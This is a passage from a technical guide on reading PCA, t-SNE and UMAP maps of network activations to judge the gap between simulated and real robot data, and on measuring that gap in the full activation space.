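$$\mu_{i\to j} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(a_i,a_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors and $\rho_i$ is the distance from input $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The program chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The weights are called "fuzzy" because a link can partly exist.

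Subtracting $\rho_i$ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is, which has a large effect on unusual inputs. Suppose $k=3$, a simulated image has neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and an unusual real image has neighbours at 10.0, 10.5 and 11.0. The distances beyond the nearest neighbour are 0, 0.5 and 1 in both cases, so both images get weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

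The links can differ in the two directions, and UMAP combines them by

$$\mu_{ij} = 1-(1-\mu_{i\to j})(1-\mu_{j\to i}).$$

Weights of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, become 0.6. On the map, the similarity of two points is $\nu_{ij} = (1+\alpha\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2\beta})^{-1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on a setting for how tightly points may pack. The published objective is to minimise

$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[\mu_{ij}\log\nu_{ij} + (1-\mu_{ij})\log(1-\nu_{ij})\Big].$$

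The first term attracts linked points and the second repels unlinked ones. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, find that repulsion controls cluster boundaries and the distances between clusters, while attraction has subtler effects.

Computing the repulsion between every pair of points would take too long, so UMAP samples pairs. It picks a link with a probability that depends on the link's weight, pulls the two linked points together, then pushes one of them away from a few random points (five by default).

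This shortcut changes what UMAP optimises. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, calculated the average effect of the sampling. Let $m$ be the number of random points per pull and $d_i$ the sum of the weights of input $i$'s links, typically close to $\log_2 k$. In the published objective, the repulsion between two points has weight $1-\mu_{ij}$, which is 1 for nearly every pair. In the actual procedure, it has weight

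$$\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n}.$$

On a dataset of gene activity in worm cells, the intended weight averaged 0.9999 but the largest actual weight was 0.0043. (Strictly, UMAP's average step doesn't minimise any fixed objective. To get one, they also pushed the random points away in return, which left the maps qualitatively unchanged.)

With so little repulsion, the best map similarity for a pair is

$$\nu_{ij}^* = \frac{\mu_{ij}}{\mu_{ij}+(d_i+d_j)m/2n}.$$

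For 2,000 inputs, $k=15$ and $m=5$, the repulsion weight is about 0.01. A weak link with $\mu_{ij}=0.1$ then has a target of 0.91, a strong one with $\mu_{ij}=0.9$ has 0.99, and unlinked pairs have 0. In effect, UMAP reproduces which inputs are neighbours but discards most of the information about how close they are. When Damrich and Hamprecht reversed the weights on the worm data, so that the farthest of each cell's neighbours attracted it most, the map was about as good as before. In another test, UMAP shrank a flat ring of points almost to a thin circle, even though the data were already two-dimensional.

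When simulated and real inputs are compared, a UMAP map mainly shows whether real inputs have simulated inputs among their nearest neighbours. If no input has a nearest neighbour from the other set, the two sets can form separate clusters whether the gap between them is small or large.

### Fitting on both domains together

In a joint fit, the engineer puts the simulated and real vectors into one table and runs the method once. Real inputs can then influence the PCA axes and be one another's neighbours, so real images unlike anything in the simulator can form their own group. A joint map is therefore better for finding out whether there is a gap at all. However, it provides no fixed reference, because the engineer has to fit again when a new batch of real images arrives, and the simulated points may move too.

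Unequal group sizes cause problems in a joint fit. Takaeda (2026), in *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, made a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, 5% of which differed from the rest. PCA put this minority in roughly the right place, with a correlation of 0.68 between true and mapped distances from minority to majority points, but lost its internal structure (−0.03). t-SNE preserved the minority's internal structure well (0.66), but its distance from the majority on the map was almost unrelated to the true distance. Takaeda works for a company that sells a competing method, though anyone can rerun the code for PCA and t-SNE.

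A joint fit also doesn't guarantee that isolated real inputs will stand out. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) applied UMAP to two-dimensional data with two clusters and two obvious outliers. Although UMAP had no dimensions to remove, it placed the outliers inside the clusters, probably because it gives each point a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour.

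### Fitting on simulated data and placing real data afterwards

A one-sided fit builds the map from simulated vectors only and then places the real ones on it. The map shows which simulated inputs each real input most resembles, and it stays the same from one batch of real data to the next. This makes it convenient for monitoring a deployed robot, but it can hide variation in the real data that the simulator lacks.

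PCA makes this kind of fit easy because the same formula applies to any new vector. The engineer subtracts the average of the simulated activations from the vector, then projects the result onto the components computed from the simulated activations.

Standard t-SNE cannot add new points to an existing map. It adjusts the positions directly and has no formula that turns an activation vector into a position. Its probabilities also depend on every pair of inputs, so a new input changes the whole problem. The t-SNE program in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, therefore has no function for adding points. Other programs, such as openTSNE, work around this by freezing the old points and moving only the new one. *FloDR* (2026) describes one such procedure, which finds the new point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original data, then adjusts its position 200 times to bring it closer to them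 on the map.

UMAP's function for new points works similarly. It finds the new input's nearest neighbours among the fitted inputs and computes link weights as before. According to the documentation for *umap_transform*, a function in the R version of UMAP called uwot, the new point can start at the weighted average of its neighbours' positions. The program then applies attraction and repulsion only to the new point. In the example of the strange real image, the weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17 mean that 63% of the attraction would be towards the nearest simulated image, even though it is at a distance of 10. Because only simulated inputs can attract a new point, a hundred strange real images cannot pull each other into a separate group.

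Placing new data on an existing UMAP map works well when the new data resemble the old. umap-learn is the main Python program for UMAP. In its documentation page *Transforming New Data with UMAP*, a classifier that used only map coordinates correctly labelled 98% of newly placed handwritten digits. Placement can work badly when the new data include something the old data lacked. Another page, *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP*, fits UMAP to about 27,000 digits without any 2s, then places 30,000 digits that include them. Many of the 2s land on top of other digits, and some scatter between the clusters.

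Parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to compute the positions, has a similar problem at first. The documentation's remedy is to train that network further on the new data while holding 1% of the original points near their old positions, after which the 2s form a clear cluster. This is a compromise between the two kinds of fit, since the new data help shape the map.

UMAP can also make ordinary new points look stranger than they are. *On Out-of-sample Embedding in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2026) found that it often places them around the edges of clusters instead of inside. Each time UMAP pulls a new point toward a neighbour, it also pushes it away from several other points. In the middle of a cluster, these pushes come from all sides and roughly cancel, but near the edge they come mostly from one side and drive the point outward. A rim of real points around a simulated cluster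 may therefore be an artefact.

A simple control is to leave some simulated inputs out of the fit and place them on the map the same way as the real ones. If the held-out simulated points also form a rim, the rim is not evidence about the simulator.

### The PCA residual

The variation that a one-sided PCA map leaves out is easy to measure. Let $\bar a_{\text{sim}}$ be the average simulated vector and $V_k$ the matrix whose columns are the first $k$ simulated components. The residual of a vector $a$ is the length of the part that these components cannot reproduce:

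$$r(a) = \big\lVert (a-\bar a_{\text{sim}}) - V_kV_k^\top(a-\bar a_{\text{sim}})\big\rVert.$$

In the mug and bowl example, the two simulated vectors define a single component, the line between them. The simulated mug is at 0.57 on this line and the simulated bowl at −0.57. The real mug is at 0.49 and the real bowl at −0.37, each on the same side as its simulated counterpart, so there is no obvious gap. But the real vectors' residuals are 0.71 and 0.68, almost entirely because of unit 3, which hardly varied in the simulator.

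Takaeda ran a larger test of the same situation but did not compute residuals. Takaeda made the maps from normal data only, and the anomalies resembled normal points except for a large shift in directions along which the normal data never varied. On both the PCA and UMAP maps, the median anomaly was 0.97 times as far from the centre as a typical normal point. New normal points had ratios of 0.87 on the PCA map and 0.94 on the UMAP map, so the anomalies looked ordinary. For PCA, this follows from the geometry, because a shift at right angles to the components does not change a point's projected position and goes entirely into the residual.

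It is better to keep enough components for, say, 95% of the simulated variance than to use $k=2$, where the residual includes all the ordinary simulated variation that doesn't fit on a two-dimensional map. The residuals of real inputs should then be compared with those of held-out simulated inputs, because the components fit the inputs used to compute them better than they fit new ones. If only 5% of held-out simulated images have a residual above some value but 60% of real images do, the real images contain variation that the simulated ones lack.

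The residual can be small even when a real input differs from every simulated one. A real scene that is brighter than any simulated one may lie farther along an existing component, so it would appear outside the simulated range on the map but have a small residual. Conditions that were simulated separately but never together, such as night and rain, can also leave little residual. The engineer can learn more by running PCA on the residual vectors of the real inputs, before taking their lengths. The first component of this second PCA is the main direction in which real inputs vary outside the simulated components.

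### Patterns on the map

The engineer colours each point by domain, simulated or real, and looks for places where the two colours separate. Colouring a second copy of the map by object, lighting or site helps the engineer tell differences in content from differences in rendering.

| Pattern | First hypothesis | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups, each with every kind of content | Something affects all real inputs, such as sensor noise, colour balance or a preprocessing error | Send the same real images through both pipelines |
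| One cluster per kind of content, each split by domain | A similar difference, but smaller than the differences between kinds of content | Compare paired inputs |
| Partial overlap | The simulator reproduces some conditions better than others, or the mix of content differs | Colour by condition and balance the two sets |
| Real points in regions with no simulated ones | The simulator never produces those objects or conditions | Look at the real inputs in that region |
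| Simulated points with no real ones nearby | The simulator produces unrealistic situations, or ones that the real sample missed | Look at the simulator settings and collect more real data |
| Complete overlap | This layer has no gap, or the projection has hidden it | Check the residuals and later PCA components |

Simulated points with no real neighbours are often deliberate. An engineer who uses domain randomisation may want a wide cloud of simulated points that surrounds the real ones.

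Unfamiliar inputs can land near clusters of training data. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026), many images from outside the training distribution lay apart from the training clusters, but some lay close to particular clusters, more noticeably with UMAP than with t-SNE. Overlap in part of a map is therefore only a reason to inspect the inputs there.

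If the inputs are paired, a line between each real point and its simulated counterpart makes the map easier to read. A constant shift appears as parallel lines of equal length on a PCA map, but on a t-SNE or UMAP map the same shift can produce lines that vary in direction and length.

### Settings to vary and report

The most important settings are the perplexity in t-SNE (a common default is 30) and the number of neighbours $k$ in UMAP (a common default is 15). Small values show fine detail but can make random noise look like clusters, as McInnes and colleagues show with points spread evenly through a cube. Large values give more weight to the overall layout.

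Both settings should also suit the size of the smaller domain. With only 20 real inputs, each has only 19 possible real neighbours. At a perplexity of 50, some of each real input's neighbour probability must therefore go to simulated inputs, even if the domains are far apart. For a few thousand inputs, sensible values to try are 5, 15, 30 and 50, with several random seeds for each. A pattern that appears at only one value is a weak basis for changing a simulator.

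UMAP's minimum distance mostly affects appearance, with low values packing the points tightly and higher ones spreading them out. A PCA step before t-SNE matters more. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 dimensions, which saves time and removes some noise. But if the gap between the simulated and real activations lies in a direction with little variance, PCA can remove it before t-SNE starts. Running t-SNE with 30, 100 and all dimensions is a quick way to check for this.

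The caption or methods section should give the number of inputs from each domain, whether the map was fitted to both domains or only one, the scaling, the distance measure, the starting positions and the seeds. For PCA, it should also give the share of variance on each axis. It should include the software version, because umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_* contains a warning that the defaults for finding neighbours, choosing starting positions and laying out the map will change in a future release. The dots should be drawn in random order so that one domain doesn't cover the other.

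## False separations and hidden differences

A map can show a wide gap between simulated and real inputs even when their activation vectors differ only slightly. It can also show the two groups overlapping when they are easy to tell apart in the full activation space. The first error can lead an engineer to look for a fault that the simulator doesn't have, and the second can hide a real one.

### How t-SNE exaggerates a gap

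The gap between two clusters on a t-SNE map is poor evidence of how distinct they are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any dataset with clear clusters has "impostors", datasets with much weaker clusters and exactly the same t-SNE maps. The paper measures cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares each input's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart, and 0 means no separation.

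Suppose the squared distance is 1 between any two inputs from the same domain and 9 between any simulated input and any real one. The distances are 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to about 0.04. Inputs from different domains are now hardly farther apart than inputs from the same domain, but t-SNE produces the same plot.

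The reason is in the formula for the neighbour probabilities. With a constant $C$ added to every squared distance $d^2$, it becomes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The factor containing $C$ cancels. The same width $\sigma_i$ then gives the same probabilities and perplexity, so the search for $\sigma_i$ ends at the same value as before. The rest of the procedure uses only these probabilities. In the example, t-SNE depends on the difference 9 − 1 = 8, and 109 − 101 is also 8.

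Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the map either, because $\sigma_i$ scales in proportion. To make an impostor, Bergam and colleagues multiply all the squared distances by a tiny number and then add 1, which leaves every distance close to 1. They prove more generally that if a dataset has silhouette score $S$, then for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 there is another dataset with score $\epsilon S$ and the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity (Theorem 3).

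They also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were far weaker, but its t-SNE map was almost impossible to tell from the original's. Each cell kept the same neighbours in the same order, and only the distances changed. The two UMAP maps were also much alike, except for the positions of the clusters.

The theorem limits what we can conclude from a plot alone, but it does not show that most plots are this misleading. An exact impostor needs almost as many dimensions as there are inputs (2,637 for the blood cells), so a layer with 512 units could not contain one for 10,000 inputs.

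But ordinary noise can produce approximate versions. Random noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $D$ units adds about $2Ds^2$ to every squared distance. In the earlier example of a layer with 25,088 units, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.045 adds about 100 to each squared distance, give or take 1.

This case also shows that a low silhouette score doesn't rule out a gap. With large groups, the centroids of the two domains are about 2.8 apart, while the noise along the line between them is only 0.045, so a classifier could separate the domains easily. The t-SNE map correctly shows that the domains differ, but not how small the difference is compared with the overall spread. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant shift may help filter out such noise.

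### Small changes with large effects

Conversely, nearly identical datasets can produce very different maps. Suppose t-SNE can produce two particular maps from the same number of points, such as one with two neat clusters and one with a shapeless blob. By Theorem 5, there are two datasets that produce those maps even though their squared distances all agree to within 1%, or any smaller tolerance. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points and changed the distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE and UMAP each produced very different maps.

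Distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal, so the shape of a map of real activations can depend on trivial differences. This may be happening if nearly all the pairwise distances are within a percent or two of one another, and a histogram of them is a quick way to check.

A single extra point can hide a real separation in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, though the PCA map hardly changed.

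This happens because, in a high-dimensional space, the average is unusually close to all the inputs. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster, two members of the cluster are typically about 63 apart but only about 45 from the cluster's centre. When the two clusters are close together, their members are not much farther from the overall average than from their own centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most inputs and takes much of the probability that would otherwise hold each cluster together. The effect is strongest at low perplexity. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could still distort its clusters.

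Some data-cleaning scripts replace missing values with each unit's average. If the recording for an input failed completely, an engineer using such a script would accidentally add a point exactly at the dataset's average. Deleting failed recordings is safer than filling them in.

### Real inputs far from every simulated one

t-SNE is especially unreliable for showing how unusual an input is. Bergam and colleagues measure this by the widest empty strip that separates one point from all the others, divided by the largest distance between any two of the others. (They count that largest distance as at least 1.) They prove that on a t-SNE map of a large dataset this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however extreme the input was. In their experiments it was seldom above 0.2.

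The cause is the averaging step that guarantees every input a minimum total neighbour probability. If a point moves far from all the others on the map, its similarity to them falls towards zero. This similarity no longer matches the guaranteed minimum, so the minimisation pulls the point back.

In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 were fraudulent and lay well away from the rest. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones. Bergam and colleagues also added 1,100 distant outliers to the vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles, and the topic clusters in the t-SNE plot stayed intact. t-SNE tended to place outliers at the edges of clusters, while UMAP often put them deep inside.

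Suppose 1% of a robot's camera frames come from a failing sensor and have activations unlike any in the simulator. On a t-SNE map, those frames could appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster, and frames ten times as far away could appear in much the same place. If there are enough similar frames, they may form their own cluster, but its position won't show how far they are from the simulated data. The PCA residual and the distance to the nearest simulated input in the full activation space are better ways to find such frames.

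### How PCA hides a gap

PCA handles a single distant point well, but it can hide a consistent difference between the domains. Suppose two simulated inputs have activation vectors (0, 0) and (2, 0), and two real ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second, so the first principal component is the first coordinate. On a map that shows only this component, the simulated inputs are at −1 and 1, exactly where the real ones are.

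But the second coordinate is 0 for both simulated inputs and 1 for both real ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the domains perfectly. The first component accounts for 80% of the variance, so a high percentage on the axis label doesn't rule out a hidden gap. In one study of robots, a classifier separated domains that overlapped on the map.

t-SNE and UMAP might hide this gap too, because each simulated input is closer to its real counterpart (a distance of 1) than to the other simulated input (a distance of 2).

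PCA and UMAP can give different pictures of the same vectors. In *Focus on What Matters*, Abbes, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress fetal ultrasound images into 128-number vectors and reconstruct the images from them. They trained it on images from two hospitals, then fed it images from a third. The three hospitals overlapped heavily on a PCA map, but on a UMAP map of the same vectors, the third hospital's images were partly in regions of their own.

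Measurements in all 128 dimensions showed that the third hospital's images were almost completely separate from those of the first two, a difference that PCA had hidden and UMAP had shown but understated. Abbes and colleagues calculated each image's Mahalanobis distance, its distance from the average training image adjusted for how much the training images vary in each direction. A random image from the third hospital has a larger distance than a random image from the first two 99.6% of the time.

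All of these images were real, so the gap reflects differences between hospitals, such as their scanners and operators, and not a simulator's faults. The gap also depended on which hospital the team held out. The corresponding figures for the other two were 87% and 75%.

### Misreadings and legitimate uses

Scientists often draw stronger conclusions from such maps than the methods support. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Comparing clusters was the most common use, in 46 of them. The review calls misinterpretation common, though it doesn't count how many papers contained errors. Typical mistakes were:

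- treating the distance between clusters on a non-linear map as a real distance
- giving meaning to the axes or quadrants of a t-SNE or UMAP plot
- running statistical tests on the map coordinates instead of the original data

Many papers also used the map as an informal test. If the groups separated on the map, the researchers concluded that the groups could be distinguished using the original measurements. To test this, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data.

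In one of the reviewed papers, PCA failed to distinguish three species of turmeric plant, but a method that used the species labels succeeded. With only 42 samples, though, such a method can find a separation by chance, so it needs testing on samples that were not used to fit it.

Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE will show clusters when the original data have round, well-separated ones. If the simulated and real activations form two such clusters, the map should therefore show them. But a clear separation on the map doesn't guarantee one in the data, where the separation may be weak. The proofs also don't cover every real dataset. Bergam and colleagues cite a study in which t-SNE failed to separate the clusters in well-clustered datasets that did not meet the proofs' conditions.

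Maps are also useful for deciding what to test. In another of the reviewed papers, researchers used PCA on chemical measurements of fly brains to see which molecules a drug might affect, then measured and statistically analysed the changes in those molecules. Similarly, an engineer who sees a cluster of real night-time images on a map of activations might suspect that the simulator renders headlights incorrectly, and can test that idea with further experiments.

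### Control maps

A useful control compares real inputs with other real inputs. The engineer splits the real data in half and maps the two halves with the same settings and group sizes as the simulated-real comparison. With 1,000 real inputs, each half has 500, so the simulated-real map should also use 500 inputs from each domain.

If the engineer divides the real data into groups A and B by assigning whole scenes at random, the groups should mix, apart from chance differences in content. Assigning single video frames at random makes the control too easy, because nearly identical frames end up in both groups. Dividing by camera, site or day instead shows how much real inputs vary. If two cameras separate as clearly as the simulator and a camera do, the map gives little evidence of a problem specific to the simulator.

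Shuffling the domain labels tests whether an apparent separation could be due to chance. The engineer first calculates a score, such as the average share of each input's 15 nearest neighbours on the map that come from its own domain. The engineer then leaves the points where they are, reassigns the labels at random 999 times and recalculates the score each time. If the true labels give a higher score than all 999 shuffles, the p-value is 1/1,000.

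The comparison with shuffled labels matters most when the domains have different numbers of inputs. The score expected by chance is about 50% with equal numbers of simulated and real inputs, but about 90% with 950 simulated inputs and 50 real ones, so a high score may not reflect any difference between the domains.

The right way to shuffle the labels depends on the structure of the data. If the simulator produces too many daytime images, as in the earlier example, the engineer should shuffle the labels separately within day and night. Otherwise, the test will detect the difference in content. If the data consist of paired videos of a few scenes, the engineer should swap the labels of a whole scene at once. Three scenes allow only eight arrangements. Reversing all the labels doesn't change the score, so the p-value can't be below 2/8, or 0.25, however many frames there are.

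### Why several seeds are not enough

Running t-SNE or UMAP with several random seeds catches patterns that depend on the starting positions, but a pattern that appears every time can still be spurious. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On points drawn from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, the runs agreed almost perfectly, yet they all showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution did not have.

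Every run used the same sample of points and so reproduced the same chance irregularities. The remedy is to change the data slightly as well as the random seed. Nylund and colleagues added noise or mapped random subsets, aligned the resulting maps, and took each point's median position. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the spurious structure with little effect on standard measures of map quality, but larger amounts began to damage local neighbourhoods.

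An engineer could map the activations from ten random subsets of the scenes, each with 90% of the simulated scenes and 90% of the real ones. This would help expose a map that depends on one strange input, because some of the subsets are likely to leave it out. A new set of recordings would be a better test. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that it is not well understood whether t-SNE gives similar maps for new samples from the same source.

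### Comparing neighbours on the map and in the full space

A more direct check is to compare each input's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the full activation space. Two standard measures for this are trustworthiness, which falls when inputs that are close on the map are not close in the full space, and continuity, which falls when inputs that are close in the full space end up far apart on the map.

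Both measures are averages over all inputs, so it also helps to count neighbours by domain. For each real input, the engineer counts how many of its 15 nearest neighbours are simulated, first in the full space and then on the map. If the two domains had equal numbers of inputs and were thoroughly mixed, about 7 of the 15 would typically be simulated.

| Simulated neighbours in the full space | Simulated neighbours on the map | Likely explanation |
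|---|---|---|
| About 7 | About 0 | The map has created a separation |
| About 0 | About 7 | The map has hidden a separation |
| About 0 | About 0 | The domains do separate, but the size of the gap is unknown |
| About 7 | About 7 | The neighbourhoods are mixed, although a small consistent shift may remain |

The four-point example belongs in the last row. Each input's nearest neighbour is from the other domain, even though one coordinate separates the domains perfectly.

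It is also possible to check the neighbour links before drawing any map. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, do this for t-SNE and UMAP. For each input they calculate

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{total weight of links to inputs with the same label}}{\text{total weight of all its links}}.$$

A second measure, recall, is the share of all inputs with the same label that a given input is linked to. If the links join the two domains thoroughly but the map separates them, the separation comes from how the map positions the inputs. If the links don't reflect an expected separation, changing the layout will not show it.

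For the simulated mug in the earlier t-SNE example, precision is 78% when images are labeled by object but only 15% when they are labeled by domain, which fits the map's tendency to group those images by object.

However, neighbour checks can't reveal that t-SNE has turned a slight gap into a wide one, because the impostor datasets keep every input's neighbours in the same order.

### The Gap Index

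*Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots with the Gap Index* (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) checks the empty spaces on the map. The method joins the points on the map into triangles that cover the plot without overlapping, then compares each triangle with the one that the same three inputs form in the full space.

Let $a_t$ be triangle $t$'s share of the total area on the map and $b_t$ its share of the total area in the full space. The distortion of the triangle is

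$$D_t = \frac{a_t-b_t}{\max(a_t,b_t)}.$$

A triangle that covers 20% of the map but only 2% of the area in the full space has a distortion of 0.9, which means that the map has stretched it. Negative values mean that the map has compressed it. The Gap Index is an average of the sizes of these distortions that gives large triangles more weight, and it simplifies to

$$\text{GI} = \frac{\sum_t |a_t-b_t|}{\sum_t \max(a_t,b_t)}.$$

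A value of 0 means that all the proportions are right, and values near 1 mean severe distortion.

Ros and colleagues tested the Gap Index on 2,000 points spread at random over a flat square. PCA reproduced the square, but t-SNE broke it into clumps with gaps between them. Trustworthiness and a common measure of distance errors were nearly the same for both maps, but the Gap Index was much worse for the t-SNE map. In another test, they gradually pulled the points of a map into artificial clumps. The index rose from 0.44 to 0.75, while the other measures stayed almost constant.

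Clusters can be real even when the index is high. Ros and colleagues also mapped the last hidden layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. t-SNE showed ten clusters, one per digit, as expected from such an accurate network. The index was still 0.81, because t-SNE had greatly stretched the spaces between the clusters. A method that tries to preserve all distances scored 0.63.

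The distortions of individual triangles are therefore more useful here than the overall score. Ros and colleagues colour stretched areas red and compressed areas blue. A bright red strip between the simulated and real points means the gap is relatively narrower than it looks, and a blue strip means it is relatively wider.

The index can miss distortions such as a uniform stretch of the whole map in one direction, because this leaves every triangle's share of the area unchanged. A more serious problem for activation vectors is that distances in a high-dimensional space can be so similar that all the triangles have nearly the same area there. The index then mostly reflects how densely the points are packed on the map, and almost any empty strip will look stretched, including one that marks a real difference between the domains. Ros and colleagues suggest trying another distance measure in such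 cases, such as the sum of the absolute differences between units.

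## Measuring the gap in the full activation space

A map can suggest that simulated and real inputs differ, but the distances on it don't reliably show by how much. A published map should therefore come with at least one measure calculated from the full activation vectors. The common measures are sensitive to different things, as a small example shows.

Suppose a layer has a single unit, and an engineer records its value for 1,000 simulated and 1,000 real inputs. The value is −1 for half of the simulated inputs and 1 for the other half. It is −3 for half of the real inputs and 3 for the other half. Both sets of values average 0, but they have no values in common.

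| Measure | Result in the example | Expected with no gap | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 0 | 0 | None |
| Silhouette score | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour separability | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 4 | 0 | None |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 0 | None |
| Gromov–Wasserstein distance | 2 | 0 | None |
| Squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.93 | 0 | 2 |
| Proxy A-distance, single threshold | 1 | 0 | 2 |
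| Proxy A-distance, best classifier | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The third column assumes very large samples. With small ones, several of these measures are well above zero even when there is no gap.

### Centroid distance

The simplest measure is the distance between the average activation vectors of the two domains, $\lVert c_{\text{sim}} - c_{\text{real}}\rVert$. It detects a shift that affects most real inputs in the same direction, such as a colour cast from the camera. It misses differences in spread, as in the example, and shifts that cancel out, such as when real mugs move one way and real bowls move equally far the other way.

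Biruduganti, Yardi and Ankile (2025), in *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, used this distance to compare 23 pretrained image encoders on more than 50,000 simulated and real frames of a robot arm assembling a small table. For each encoder, they reduced the vectors with PCA, rescaled every component to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the squared centroid distance from 1. They also trained a single-layer network to predict the robot's motor commands from the vectors, because an encoder that produced the same vector for every image would have no gap but would be useless.

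Encoders trained on images of people or robots handling objects generally did better than those trained on general images. MCR, which was trained on robot data, did best overall. However, the t-SNE plots rarely showed overlap between the domains, even for encoders with close centroids. Either the domains differed in ways not reflected in their centroids, or t-SNE exaggerated a small gap. A domain classifier or an MMD test could have helped determine which.

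There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Rescaling by the smallest and largest values lets a single extreme image change the score. The motor-command score came from the error on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the predictions generalise. Biruduganti and colleagues also left robot trials to future work.

### Silhouette score

For input $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other inputs in its own domain and $b(i)$ its average distance to the inputs in the other domain. Its silhouette score is

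$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

and the overall score is the average over all inputs.

In the example, a simulated input is on average 1 away from the other simulated inputs and 3 away from the real ones, so it scores 0.67. A real input is on average 3 away from both sets, so it scores 0. The overall score of 0.33 doesn't show this difference, so it is better to report the two domains separately.

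The overall score can also rise just because one set becomes more varied. In a layer with many units, two normally distributed sets with the same centroid score about 0 if their spreads are equal, and about 0.15 if one has three times the standard deviation of the other.

This matters for a study of rendered insects, *Meshless Domain Randomization via Explicit Parameter Perturbation of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026). De Carvalho, Souza and colleagues filmed a moth and a fly with mobile phones, then rebuilt each insect with Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. They used activation vectors from a general image network to compare real frames with renderings, with 100 images per category.

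| Compared with real frames | Moth | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain renderings | 0.1436 | 0.1532 |
| Renderings with domain randomisation | 0.2235 | 0.1847 |

de Carvalho and colleagues interpret the low scores in the first row as a narrow gap and the increase in the second as greater variety. Greater variety could explain the increase, but so could a shift of the randomised images away from the real ones. The pipeline also puts the insects on random backgrounds, whereas the real frames had their backgrounds removed. On the UMAP map, even the plain renderings formed their own clusters beside the real images, despite their low scores.

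### Nearest-neighbour separability

This measure, also called the Thornton index or geometric separability index, is the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour comes from the same domain. *Measuring group-separability in geometrical space for evaluation of pattern recognition* (2019) gives the formula as

$$\text{GSI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i, x_i'),$$

where $x_i'$ is the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, and $f$ is 1 if they have the same label and 0 if not. With equal numbers of inputs, the index is about 0.5 for thoroughly mixed domains and 1 for fully separated ones.

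The separability index is easy to interpret and can detect differences of any shape, but it doesn't measure how far apart the domains are once they have separated. In *A note on the separability index*, Mthembu and Marwala (2008) started with two overlapping clusters, with an index of 0.54, and gradually moved them apart. The index rose to 1 and stayed there, however far apart the clusters were.

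With paired inputs, the index can fall well below 0.5. In the earlier four-point example of a gap that PCA hides, it is 0.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance treats each domain as a normal distribution and compares the averages $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$:

$$d_F^2 = \lVert\mu_{\text{sim}}-\mu_{\text{real}}\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{sim}}+\Sigma_{\text{real}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{sim}}\Sigma_{\text{real}})^{1/2}\right).$$

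Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single unit, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. In the example, this is $0^2 + (1-3)^2 = 4$. FID is the same formula applied to the activations of the image network Inception.

Unlike the centroid distance, this measure also detects differences in spread and in how units vary together, but it misses all other differences. Suppose the real values were 0 for 750 inputs, −2 for 125 and 2 for 125. Their average would be 0 and their standard deviation 1, the same as for the simulated inputs, so the Fréchet distance would be 0 even though the two sets still have no values in common.

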